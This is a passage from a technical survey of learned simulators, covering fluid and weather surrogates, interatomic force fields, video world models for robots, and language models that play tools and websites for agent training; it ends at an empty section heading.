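Neural networks learn broad patterns before fine ones, a tendency called spectral bias. Any field on a line can be written as a sum of waves, and the wavenumber $k$ counts how many cycles of a wave fit across the domain. Duraisamy trained a small network on a sum of four waves of equal height, with wavenumbers 1, 3, 7 and 15. The network needed 158 times as many training iterations to learn the finest wave as the broadest. In theory, training time grows roughly with $k^2$, which would make the ratio 225. By the same rule, resolving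 detail ten times finer takes about 100 times as much training.

The usual training loss, mean squared error, makes this worse because it measures each wave's absolute error. In turbulence the smallest eddies carry very little energy, so even large relative errors in them barely change the loss. In Dai and colleagues' ordinary surrogate, the relative error near the smallest scales reached 304%, so the error was larger than the signal.

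Some detail is also missing from the data. If a coarse grid cannot show whether a small eddy turns left or right, and both are equally likely, the prediction with the lowest mean squared error is no eddy. A larger network would make the same prediction. Generative models can generate one of the possible eddies, which restores a realistic amount of detail but does not reveal which eddy was there.

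Losing fine detail leads to errors in the large-scale flow, because viscosity drains energy mainly at the smallest scales and sharp fronts control how much heat or momentum crosses a region. If the surrogate gets these effects wrong, it miscalculates the large-scale flow at the next step and soon receives inputs unlike its training data. Duraisamy gives the example of a combustor, where stability depends on the delay between the release of heat and the pressure wave. The wave's period is about a millisecond, so an error of a tenth of a millisecond or more in the delay can make an unstable burner look stable.

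Duraisamy also tested rollouts on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard one-dimensional example of chaos. He trained a Fourier neural operator, a network that works directly on the solution's component waves, to predict one step, then fed its predictions back in as inputs. The table gives the relative error in the energy of each band of waves, averaged over the rollout. A value of 1 means the error is as large as the true energy.

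| Wavenumbers | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 6–15 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 16–31 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 1.07 |
| 32–47 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 0.40 |
| 48–63 | 8,270 | 8,370 | 2,480 |
| 64–95 | 145 million | 123 million | 38 million |

The figures at the bottom are enormous because the true energy in those bands is almost zero, so even a faint ripple gives a huge ratio. They still show that the surrogate preserves fine ripples that the equation damps out, much as the turbulence surrogate kept the random noise. The broad waves were also wrong, with the lowest band holding six times its true energy at the end of run 2. Across all the designs and training set-ups that Duraisamy tried, errors grew faster than the Lyapunov exponent implies, typically by a factor of a few.

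It is unclear how much of this comes from spectral bias. Duraisamy treats it as the main source of the errors that accumulate in a rollout. But Dai and colleagues later made their surrogate last 34 times longer without changing the loss that neglects small scales. At least in their flow, poor fine detail mostly degraded the statistics, while the amplification of disturbances determined when the rollout collapsed.

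### Weather models without the butterfly effect

AI weather models such as Pangu-Weather learn to predict the state of the global atmosphere, usually in steps of 6 to 24 hours. They are trained on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. On many common measures, they beat the best physics-based forecasts while using a tiny fraction of the computing power.

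They nevertheless lack a property that meteorologists expect of the atmosphere, the butterfly effect in its strict sense. In popular use, the term means that a tiny disturbance eventually changes the weather. In the strict sense, smaller disturbances also grow faster. Each halving of the initial error therefore adds less forecasting time than the one before, whereas in ordinary chaos every halving adds the same amount. If the gains were two days, then one, then half a day and so on, even perfect instruments could add only four days in total.

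Researchers test whether a weather model reproduces the fast growth of small disturbances by running many forecasts from almost identical starting states and measuring how quickly the winds diverge. Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that an AI weather model failed this test. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues repeated it with more models in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026). In the physics-based models, the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models, disturbances of every size grew at the same modest rate. The AI models are still chaotic, but they lack the especially fast growth that begins at small scales.

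Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They tested this explanation by training twelve networks of identical design on Lorenz 96, a toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect, and its errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate. A network trained on every variable at every solver step reproduced the true rate fairly well and showed error growth like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than the first network's.

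Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its developers released separate networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hour. The 24-hour network forecast skilfully for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour network, disturbances grew rapidly at a rate that depended on their size, but its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. This evidence is weaker than that from the toy atmosphere, because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps per day and so has more chances to add growth of its own. It also produced more variation at the smallest scales than the reanalysis contains. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that its behaviour is the real butterfly effect.

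Developers train newer models to generate a set of possible forecasts with the right spread. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four of these models with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF, using 50 forecasts per model from one start date in June 2021. In all four, differences between forecasts expanded from smaller to larger scales over time, as they should. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of these differences at small scales, but their data support this for only one model.

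At wavelengths of about 400 kilometres, three of the models (GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3) began with nearly the maximum spread possible at that scale, so their spread had little room to grow. Only NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a physics-based core with learned components, started low enough for a real test, at less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's spread. Its spread shrank over the first few hours and then levelled off. This result may have another explanation, because 400 kilometres is close to the finest scale the model resolves and its core filters out such short waves for stability. The experiment also showed a separate fault in GenCast and AIFS-ENS, which accumulated energy at small scales, while in the physics-based ensemble energy moved to larger scales.

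Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the missing butterfly effect is harmless in forecasts of large weather patterns some days ahead, and even helps make them accurate. The network learns the average influence of small motions without tracking them, and so avoids the rapid errors they cause. Physics-based models already omit sound waves for a similar reason, but sound waves hardly affect the weather, whereas small-scale motions do. An ensemble that spreads too slowly is overconfident, so a user who relied on it would underestimate the chance of an unlikely storm. Hassanzadeh and colleagues expect the missing butterfly effect to cause the most trouble in climate emulators, which run for years.

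### Record-breaking extremes

Researchers disagree about whether AI models handle extreme weather as well as physics-based ones. Olivetti and Messori found in 2024 that AI models did slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events, but Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2026 that AI models were worse at predicting record heat, cold and wind. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues show in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) that the result can depend heavily on the score used. They ran three AI models and ECMWF's main physics-based model from the same 708 start times in 2022, and counted a record whenever a value passed the 1979–2017 extreme for that place and month.

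Suppose the record is 40 °C. One forecast predicts 39 °C on a day that reaches 41 °C, which is a miss. Another predicts 41 °C on a day that reaches 39 °C, which is a false alarm. Three scores treat these errors differently:

| Score | Penalty for the miss | Penalty for the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary squared error | 4 | 4 |
| Squared error on record days only | 4 | not counted |
| Squared error weighted towards values above the record | 1 | 3 |

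The physics-based model predicted records more often than the AI models and made more false alarms. The AI models predicted too few records, and most of their errors were missed records. The physics-based model tended to score better when only record days were counted, while the AI models generally did better on the weighted scores.

Scoring only the days when a record occurred rewards a forecaster who predicts a record every day. The weighted score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which favours cautious forecasts. Biegert and colleagues also found that the differences came mainly from miscalibration, meaning predicted values that are systematically too high or too low, and much less from an inability to tell dangerous days from ordinary ones. Correcting the forecasts statistically might therefore close much of the gap. Until someone does so, a flood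 or heat warning service has reason to prefer the model that misses fewer records, because for such a service a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

### Forces between atoms

A molecular simulation moves atoms in tiny time steps according to the forces on them. In nature, these forces come from an energy $V(x)$ that depends on the positions $x$ of all the atoms:

$$F(x) = -\nabla V(x)$$

The force on each atom points in the direction in which the potential energy $V$ falls fastest. If the atoms return to where they started, $V$ returns to its original value, so the forces have done no net work. Without outside influence, the sum of $V$ and the kinetic energy stays constant.

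A learned force field can respect this rule by predicting $V$ and differentiating it. Some developers have the network predict the forces directly, which is faster. But nothing then guarantees that any energy exists from which the predicted forces could come. A particle on a spring in two dimensions illustrates the danger. Let the true force be $(-x, -y)$ and the predicted force

$$\hat F = (-x - cy,\; -y + cx)$$

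With $c = 0.01$, the prediction is off by 1% of the true force at every point. But the extra part always pushes sideways, so a particle of mass 1 circling in that direction gains about 6% in energy on every lap and has twice its original energy after 11 laps. The errors in a real force field point in many directions and partly cancel, but a simulation may run for millions of steps. A thermostat, which holds the simulation's temperature steady, can remove the surplus heat without correcting the forces that produce it.

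Even forces derived from an energy can fail. *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (Ananth and Yue, 2026) cites a 2022 benchmark in which Fu and colleagues found that force accuracy poorly predicted whether simulations would be stable. Accuracy tests average over ordinary arrangements of atoms, but a long simulation eventually reaches an unusual one, such as two atoms pressed almost together, where a single badly wrong force can make the system fly apart. Training data rarely cover such arrangements, partly because the quantum-mechanical calculations used to generate the data often fail for them.

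In October 2026, Ananth and Yue proved how wide this gap between force error and simulation can be. They considered a crystal in which every atom vibrates about its own rest position as if on a spring. For $N$ atoms there are $d = 3N$ coordinates. The aim of the simulation is to visit arrangements as often as they occur in the real crystal at a given temperature, which is the Boltzmann distribution $\pi$. Their first theorem states that some learned energy $\hat V$ exists for which, once $d$ is large enough,

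$$\text{energy and force errors} \le e^{-\Omega(d)}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi_T, \pi) \ge 1 - e^{-\Omega(d)} \quad \text{for all } T \le e^{cd}$$

Here $\hat\pi_T$ is the distribution of arrangements after simulating for a time $T$, and TV is total variation distance, which is at most 1. The constant $c$ is positive, and $\Omega(d)$ grows at least in proportion to $d$. As the crystal gets larger, the average error in energies and forces becomes exponentially small, but for an exponentially long time almost all the arrangements the simulation visits are wrong.

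The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The errors are averages over the real crystal's own distribution, so places that it almost never visits hardly count.
- The simulation uses a Langevin thermostat, which adds friction and random kicks.
- It starts far from equilibrium, with a typical coordinate more than five standard deviations from its rest position.
- The learned energy is smooth and its forces derive from it, but it need not be local or respect physical symmetries.

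The proof gives the learned model a false energy well around the starting point. The real crystal is so rarely near that point that the well barely affects the average error. Real forces would soon pull the atoms back to their rest positions, but the learned forces hold them in the well.

A second theorem shows that the same kind of trap can occur even when the simulation starts at a training example and the network fits every training example exactly. A third, for a wider class of materials, shows that the learned model's long-run distribution can be almost entirely wrong wherever the simulation starts. In high dimensions, the volume far from the rest positions is so large that if the model sets the energy there even slightly too low, the simulation may spend nearly all its time there.

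Ananth and Yue stress that these are worst cases, which show that a small training error does not rule out such failures but do not show that any existing force field has them. In large systems, total variation can also be close to its maximum of 1 even when each atom's error is small. Suppose each of 1,000 independent simulated atoms spends 1% of its time where a real atom never goes. The chance that all of them are in permitted places at once is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%, so the total variation is nearly 1. A property that depends on one atom at a time might still be off by only about 1%, so whether the large distance matters depends on what the user wants to compute.

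### What conservation, rollout training and self-correction repair

Building a conservation law into a model removes only the errors that break that law. Deriving forces from an energy prevents the spring particle from gaining energy on every lap, but it does not prevent the false well, whose forces also come from an energy. Locality and symmetry also give limited help, since Ananth and Yue show, under further assumptions, that small errors per atom can still add up to a wrong distribution as the system grows. A guarantee for the long-run distribution requires a stronger condition, such as that the learned energy never falls more than a small amount below the true energy anywhere, including places without data.

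Dai and colleagues tried enforcing a conservation law on predictions of turbulence. Water hardly compresses, so as much of it must flow into any region as flows out. They corrected every prediction of the ordinary surrogate to satisfy this condition exactly. In the run they tested, the correction delayed failure from step 13 to step 14.

Training on rollouts addresses error growth more directly. The developer runs the surrogate for several steps and penalises the error at each one. According to Sankaran and colleagues, this lowers $L$ but increases the one-step error $\epsilon$. That tradeoff is usually worthwhile for a long rollout, but in a chaotic system $L$ still cannot go below $e^{\lambda \Delta t}$.

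In the turbulence experiments, training on four-step rollouts delayed failure from step 21 to step 89. Dai and colleagues think that this method trains the surrogate on partly wrong answers, because its state drifts from the true one after a few steps but the training target is still the future of the true state. They instead gave the solver 242 disturbed states and trained the surrogate on the future that the solver computed for each. Some of these states came from the surrogate's own rollouts, and others from a search for disturbances that would make it fail. This training delayed failure to step 721, while adding the same amount of ordinary solver data delayed it only to step 47.

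The rollout lasted longer but was still inaccurate. Its enstrophy, which measures how strongly the fluid swirls, was 7.4 times too high, compared with 932 times for the ordinary surrogate. An intermediate version kept a plausible energy for 674 steps, but its flow had stopped moving at step 86, so a check of energy alone would have missed the failure. On a Fourier neural operator, the method raised the time to failure only from 17 steps to 35. It also needs a reference that can start from any state the surrogate produces. A solver can do that, but nobody can set a real greenhouse or street to an exact state.

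Self-correction adjusts a simulator's predictions while it runs. In *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations*, Liu, Zanna and Bruna (2026) trained a second network to estimate how far a predicted state has drifted from the training data, treating the drift as if it were added noise, and to remove that noise. With this correction, a simulated two-dimensional flow looked realistic for 15,000 steps, and a simple model of ocean and atmospheric currents did so for 20,000. The evidence is mostly visual, supplemented by energy spectra and measures of how smoothly the flow changes, because there is no agreed score for such long simulations.

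Self-correction also has a drawback. Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between following the previous state closely, which preserves its errors, and returning to typical states, which discards information about what was happening. In the extreme case of the second option, a weather model that picked a random day from the archive at every step would always produce realistic states, but they would be useless as forecasts. A corrector that has learned only ordinary states could also treat a rare but real event, such as a burst pipe, as an error and remove it.

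## Video world models: convincing pictures and wrong outcomes

Video world models predict camera images, unlike fluid or force-field surrogates, which predict quantities that an engineer can check against a solver. An image can look entirely right while showing something that would not have happened.

### From motor commands to frames

An action-conditioned video model takes a starting image and a list of motor commands, and returns the images that a camera would record while the robot carried them out. For the strawberry arm, the input would be one picture of the cluster and a few seconds of seven-number actions. The model generates frames in batches. The first batch starts from the real picture, and each later one starts from the end of the batch before it:

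$$\hat o_{t+1},\dots,\hat o_{t+K} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid \hat o_t,\; a_t,\dots,a_{t+K-1})$$

Here $K$ is the number of frames in a batch, $\hat o_t$ is the latest frame and the $a$ terms are the commands. Some models also receive a few older frames. The model samples one possible future and may sample a different one next time. Only the starting image is real, so errors pass from batch to batch, as in any rollout.

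*DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Nvidia's video world model of the same name. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, the model first learned from 44,000 hours of first-person video of people. Because such video doesn't record motor commands, the developers used "latent actions", compact codes inferred from what changed between one moment and the next. They then trained the model further on recordings of a particular robot to fit it to that robot's hardware. A fast version produces 10 frames a second and stays stable for over a minute.

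Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, describe the training method they applied to DreamDojo and two other model families. They compress a recording into an array of numbers $z_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,z_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon$$

The network receives this mixture along with the starting image and the actions, and learns to predict $\epsilon - z_0$, the direction from the recording to the noise. To generate a video, it starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction. The training loss averages the squared error over the whole picture. If the berry and fingertips cover 2% of the frame, the arm, the table and the wall make up the other 98% of the average, so a model can achieve a low loss while getting the grasp wrong.

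### Appearance, motion and outcome

A predicted video can look like real footage even if its arm doesn't follow the commanded path or the objects don't end up where they really would, and getting either of those right doesn't guarantee the rest. In a recording from *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a robot reaches for a piece of fruit, misses it and closes its gripper on nothing. Given the same first image and the same actions, a model generated a convincing video of a successful grasp, and the error can be detected only by comparing the video with the recording.

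In another example, the predicted arm followed the real one closely, scoring 80.8 out of 100 for alignment, but the video showed a drawer open when the real robot had closed it. Conversely, one model correctly showed a gripper holding a yellow towel, but the arm and towel took quite a different path from the real ones, scoring 9.7 for alignment.

Improving one kind of accuracy can make another worse. When Zhao and colleagues trained DreamDojo further on simulated grasps, the share of its videos without obvious visual faults rose from 63% to 97%, and the average error in the gripper's position fell from 9.5 to 7.6 pixels. But the error in the objects' positions rose from 9.6 to 11.8 pixels. Repeating the first frame would have given an error of 9.4 pixels, lower than either version of the model. Someone judging by appearance or gripper error would therefore have chosen the version that predicted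 objects less accurately.

Some false successes leave visible traces. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) uses a Gemini model to judge generated videos and instructs it to watch for objects that jump to their goal, vanish and reappear in place, or move with no robot touching them. A judge that looked only at the last frame would count all of these as successes.

### Replaying real recordings

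WorldOracle, published in October 2026, tests video models against 335 real episodes, almost ten hours in all. The tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring coloured water, and opening and closing drawers. A person operated an AgiBot G2 robot in 100 episodes and a two-armed robot called YAM in 75, and people used their own hands in another 100. These 275 episodes last about two minutes each and contain a series of attempts, about 40% of which fail. A trained policy controlled the AgiBot in the remaining 60 episodes, which are shorter.

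Each model received the first image and the recorded actions, and generated the whole episode without seeing another real frame. Five models replayed the robot episodes and three replayed the hand episodes. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 was in both groups, which makes seven models in total. Duan and colleagues used four measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

- For physical outcome, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looks at the real frame at the end of each attempt and writes short statements about it, for instance that the gripper is holding the green cup. It then marks each statement true or false for the predicted frame.
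- For spatial alignment, software finds the real arm and objects in the predicted frame and measures how far they have moved. A displacement of 30 pixels or less costs nothing, and one of 150 pixels or more scores zero.
- For local fidelity, software compares the appearance of the arm and objects and ignores the background.
- For coherence across views, it checks the arm's position in three synchronised cameras. Only models that generate all three views receive this score.

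The combined score below is the average of outcome, alignment and local fidelity, for the human-operated AgiBot episodes.

| Model | Combined, first 30 s | Combined, full episode | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 | 72.54 | 60.26 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.99 | 26.60 | 53.12 | 33.43 |
| DreamDojo | 50.56 | 27.08 | 53.32 | 37.97 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 | 51.15 | 38.31 |
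| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 | 55.64 | 42.06 |

Cosmos 3 had the second-best combined score over 30 seconds but the worst over full episodes, while IRASim went from last to second. A developer who needs two-minute rollouts therefore can't rely on a 30-second test to choose a model.

GE-Sim 2.0 did best by a wide margin. It draws the arm's path into each camera view and uses those drawings as input, which may explain why its arm stays in place so well. Over full episodes, it scored 96.96 for the arm's motion across views and 60.26 for physical outcome, but these scores use different scales, so the gap between them has no exact meaning. Applying the alignment measure to the arm and the objects separately gives a better comparison. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for objects, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model did worse on objects, though part of the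 difference probably comes from the measure, which lowers the score when an object is too small to offer many matching points. In one of the benchmark's own checks, a frame with perfect scores for outcome and local fidelity got 69.9 for alignment.

The outcome score is also not the share of attempts that a model predicted correctly. In the fruit task, the statements can cover fruit that the robot never touched, so a video in which nothing moved would still earn points. One of the hand models, JointControlVideo, kept an outcome score of about 56 over full episodes while its alignment fell from 57 to 24.

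Since GPT-5.5 both writes and judges the statements, Duan and colleagues compared the scores with human opinion. They showed 119 people pairs of predictions next to the real recording, and the choices people made agreed with the scores 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the measure. This agreement is good support for using the scores to rank models, but weaker evidence of how far a prediction that scores 60 is from reality.

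The results for AgiBot, YAM and human hands are not comparable because the models were trained differently for each. For AgiBot, they trained on 30 hours of new recordings of the same four tasks. For YAM, they trained on a public dataset with different scenes, and for human hands they had no extra training. GE-Sim 2.0's lead over the next model shrank from 19.9 points on AgiBot to 6.8 on YAM. On physical outcome over full YAM episodes, it came third with 49.4, behind Cosmos 3 (62.9) and IRASim (53.4).

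WorldOracle has co-authors from Nvidia, which makes Cosmos 3 and DreamDojo, and from the robot maker AgiBot. Shenyuan Gao, a co-author of WorldOracle, is also the first author of DreamDojo. GE-Sim 2.0's earlier training was on AgiBot's previous robot, the G1, and its listed authors include an L. Chen and an N. Wang, names that match two of WorldOracle's AgiBot co-authors. GE-Sim 2.0 may well be AgiBot's own model, so its lead on AgiBot robots deserves an independent check, which the public data and code make possible.

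### Why a miss becomes a success

WorldOracle's averages mix successful and failed attempts, so they don't show whether video world models wrongly predict success more often than failure. Many researchers expect that they do. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, as *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) notes, so a model trained on them could learn that a gripper approaching a fruit ends up holding it, whatever the exact commands.

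Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this optimism bias and define it as the probability that a model shows success when the actions would fail in reality. They altered successful action sequences in six ways, such as weakening the grip or opening the gripper too early, and tested 12 model configurations. Depending on the configuration, the model showed the expected failure in 12.8% to 87.2% of cases. Their best evidence about the cause comes from comparing the smaller DreamDojo before and after further training on mostly successful recordings of one humanoid robot. After this training, it completed 92% of ordinary tasks, up from 14%, but showed only 23.1% of the expected failures, down from 48.7%.

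That drop could also reflect poor performance on ordinary tasks. A model that completes only 14% of them will rarely show a success after any command, so it gets credit for failures it would have shown anyway. MiraBench also assumes that the altered actions fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) executed the same six kinds of alteration in a robot simulator, and 1,196 of 1,680 sequences still succeeded. Even at the strongest setting, only 158 of 336 failed. The tasks and settings differ from MiraBench's, but some of the successes it counts as false may be correct predictions.

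Xu and colleagues avoid this problem in their own tests because they know what each action sequence did. One of their models, Cosmos Policy, predicts a value for each sequence as well as images. On one set of simulated tasks, the values barely differed between sequences that failed, which averaged 0.601, and those that succeeded, which averaged 0.603. They also adapted Ctrl-World to a real arm moving a cup, using only successful demonstrations. For 65 of 71 real failures, its predicted ending was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. In a later test of 15 predictions for failing actions, the image comparison counted 13 as successes and human judges counted 8.

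A shortage of failures can't be the whole explanation, however. Cosmos Policy's training data already contained 300 failed attempts among 2,000 records, and showing it those failures more often hardly changed its predictions. Xu and colleagues argue that the data lack contrast, meaning different actions with different results from the same situation. Suppose each situation $x$ in the data comes with only one action, $\pi(x)$. Then for any predictor $f(x,a)$ that uses the action, there is one that ignores it,

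$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)),$$

and makes exactly the same predictions on all the data. If every recording that starts with the fruit on the left ends in a grasp, and every one that starts with it on the right ends in a miss, a model can predict the result from the starting picture alone. Adding a failed grasp from the left removes this shortcut, because the same picture now leads to two results. The proof shows only that ignoring the action can fit the data. A network may still learn about actions from similar situations.

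To supply the contrast, Xu and colleagues altered successful demonstrations, executed them, and trained the models on what happened. The share of 484 held-out simulated failures that received a value above 0.5 fell from 80% to between 30% and 43% across four training runs. In the main run, false alarms on successful sequences rose from 31% to 38%. On the real arm, false successes fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

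They also compared 140 of these constructed failures with 140 fresh failures of a robot policy. Training on the constructed failures gave a gap of 0.124 between the average values of successful and failing actions, compared with 0.014 for the policy failures. The comparison favours the constructed failures because the test failures came from the same six alterations. The repair also transferred poorly. Training on cup failures did not clearly help with cubes. When the training left out tilted wrists, predictions for them improved slightly on one test set and got worse on another.

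Zhao and colleagues varied the mix of data more directly. They trained copies of Cosmos 3 Nano on simulated grasps, either only on successful holds or with half of those replaced by failed attempts in which the gripper closed. Including the failures reduced the error in the object's position from 12.8 to 10.5 pixels for that kind of failure, but raised it slightly for successful holds, from 7.1 to 7.3. The mix clearly matters, but pixel error doesn't show whether the model was biased towards predicting success.

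Before any such training, the five models tested tended instead to leave objects near their starting positions, and the best of them did only 10.4% better than a copy of the first frame. Leaving a fruit in place is correct when the gripper misses it cleanly, but wrong when the gripper knocks it over. The test clips were short and simulated, so they may have looked unfamiliar to models trained on real footage. Still, the results show that a model can get a failed grasp wrong without being biased towards success.

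The models' inputs may also have made prediction easier. Zhao and colleagues gave them the gripper's recorded positions, which can reveal whether a grasp succeeded, because fingers that close on a fruit stop at its width but can close completely if they miss. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) instead uses the path computed before any contact, because logged positions already reflect the result. An agent planning its next move has only the commands, so a model that relies on recorded positions to infer the outcome would predict less accurately during planning than in the test.

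Video models can also predict failure correctly, at least in familiar scenes. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a model that chooses a robot's actions and predicts a video of the result. In a review of 20 failures in familiar scenes, 19 of the predicted videos showed the failure correctly, including one in which the gripper never released a block. In altered scenes, 13 of 20 failures came from errors in perceiving or predicting the scene. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) presents examples of a model that renders failures after faulty actions. These samples are small or selected, and the *GreenWAM* review covers only actions that the model itself chose.

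An experiment to isolate the cause would start from one model with no robot training. Researchers would train copies on equal amounts of data with the same tasks and scenes, separately varying the share of failures and whether each failure starts from the same situation as some success. They would test every copy on real successful and failed attempts, giving it only the commands. If the data mix causes the bias, a copy trained mostly on failures should show real successes as misses. Xu and colleagues found a hint of this when they labelled all the altered sequences as failures, including 580 that had succeeded, and the model's average value for successful training actions dropped to 0.147.

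If every copy predicted success too often regardless of its training mix, the training loss might be the cause, since it gives little weight to the point of contact. So far, the data seem to matter more. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, training on their new dataset cut the object error of Cosmos 3 Nano by 24.9%, and adding losses for contact regions and moving surfaces cut the remaining error by 4.4%.

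### Hidden objects and physical laws

Object permanence means that things continue to exist while hidden. Short memory makes this hard for some video models to reproduce. In WorldOracle, DreamDojo and Cosmos 3 generated each batch of frames from a single preceding frame. If the arm covers a strawberry in that frame, the input to the next batch contains no record of the strawberry. GE-Sim 2.0 also used four frames from its history. Ctrl-World used six but still deteriorated badly, so more memory alone is not enough.

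Keeping an object's identity consistent doesn't seem to ensure that a video model correctly predicts what happens to the object. MiraBench scores whether objects keep their identity when something passes in front of them. Scores range from 42.3 to a perfect 100 for Kling 3.0 Omni, a commercial video generator. The larger DreamDojo model scored 79.0 and the smaller one 58.7, but the larger model's videos showed failures after faulty actions far less often (12.8% against 48.7%).

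Scores for physical laws were much lower. Yang and colleagues tracked moving objects in the generated videos and checked, for example, whether they accelerated steadily and whether bounces got smaller. No model scored above 25.5 out of 100, and Kling scored 14.6. Scoring real footage on the same checks would show how much of this shortfall comes from the tracking software.

We cannot tell from these scores whether a model has learned a physical law or only the cases in its training data. To find out, researchers would have to choose the training data themselves, for instance by training a model on balls dropped from up to one metre and testing it on drops from two. MiraBench lacks this control because it tests finished models, whose developers chose the data. Zhao and colleagues tested objects absent from their training set, and the error was no larger (6.4 pixels, against 6.6 for familiar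 objects). But the new objects moved in the same simulator after similar grasps, so the test covered new shapes more than new physics.

Wang, Chou and colleagues, in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, predict three-dimensional scenes instead of flat images. They warn users of their online demonstration that cloth will look strange if the arms move to places the training data doesn't cover. Viewers who see strange cloth can at least tell that the prediction is unreliable, which they couldn't tell from the video of the successful fruit grasp.

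## Language models that play tools, websites and users

Much of what a software agent observes is text, such as command output, web page contents or a customer's message. A language model can write this text, so developers can use one in place of the real tool, website or customer. The model's errors can be hard to spot because an invented reply reads just like a correct one.

### One model acts and another answers

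A simulated episode proceeds in turns. The agent, usually a language model itself, receives a task and writes an action, such as a terminal command or a request to a booking system. A second language model then writes the reply that the real system would have given. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, express this as

$$\hat o_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid d,\; h_t,\; a_t)$$

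where $d$ is a description of the environment, $h_t$ is the record of the episode so far and $a_t$ is the new action. The agent reads the reply and acts again. At the end, a program or another language model decides whether the agent succeeded.

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much the model playing a system has to invent. An agent requests a customer's details from an airline's system. The model playing that system has no customer database, only the tool's specification, the airline's policy, a sample conversation and the record so far, so it makes up a date of birth, a New York address and a credit card. These inventions do no harm as long as every later reply is consistent with them.

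Safety was an early reason to build such systems. In ToolEmu (2023), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues had one language model play the tools and another look for dangerous behaviour by the agent. An agent under test could delete files or send money without hurting anyone, and a tester could set up a rare situation by describing it. For training, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* that real websites are slow to practise on and hard to reset, and that some actions on them are irreversible. Long and colleagues address the case where the original system is unavailable and only records of its past use remain.

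### Four places where the replies can mislead

In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the division into observation, action, transition and reward that Da and colleagues use for robots to software agents. Their paper is mainly a research agenda, and it applies to any tidy test environment, whether a program or a language model writes the replies. They keep the sign of the performance gap, so a positive gap means that the agent performs better in simulation than in reality.

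A transition fault occurs when simulated tools always return complete results immediately, while real ones can time out or return half a record. An agent trained only on the simulated tools gets no practice in recovering from a timeout. An action fault occurs when the agent trains with a few clearly different tools and later has to choose among many that overlap, some with nearly the same name. A reward fault occurs when the simulation scores only task completion, so the agent never learns to avoid tools that are slow or charge a fee.

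The categories overlap. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark built on the same scheme, classifies misleading tool descriptions as a reward fault, but they could equally be an observation fault because they change what the agent reads.

For observations, Liu, Chen and colleagues use the example of requests in different languages. Suppose a user asks in Chinese for a flight to Beijing, and the booking tool accepts only English city names. The agent understands the request and picks the right tool, but copies the city's name in Chinese characters, and the call fails. They cite these error rates from a study by Luo and colleagues:

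| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

Every model made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese or Hindi, even though far less text exists in Igbo. This fits the explanation that the models mostly understood the request but wrote the value in the wrong language. If they had failed to understand the requests, one would expect Igbo to be the hardest of the four languages.

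Tools differ in which language they require for the values in a call. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) measures whether the values match the user's language, which is the opposite of the English-only convention. A real tool rejects a call that breaks its convention, but a language model playing that tool can read both languages and may well accept either. If it does, the agent never gets the correction it needs.

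### A deletion that does not last

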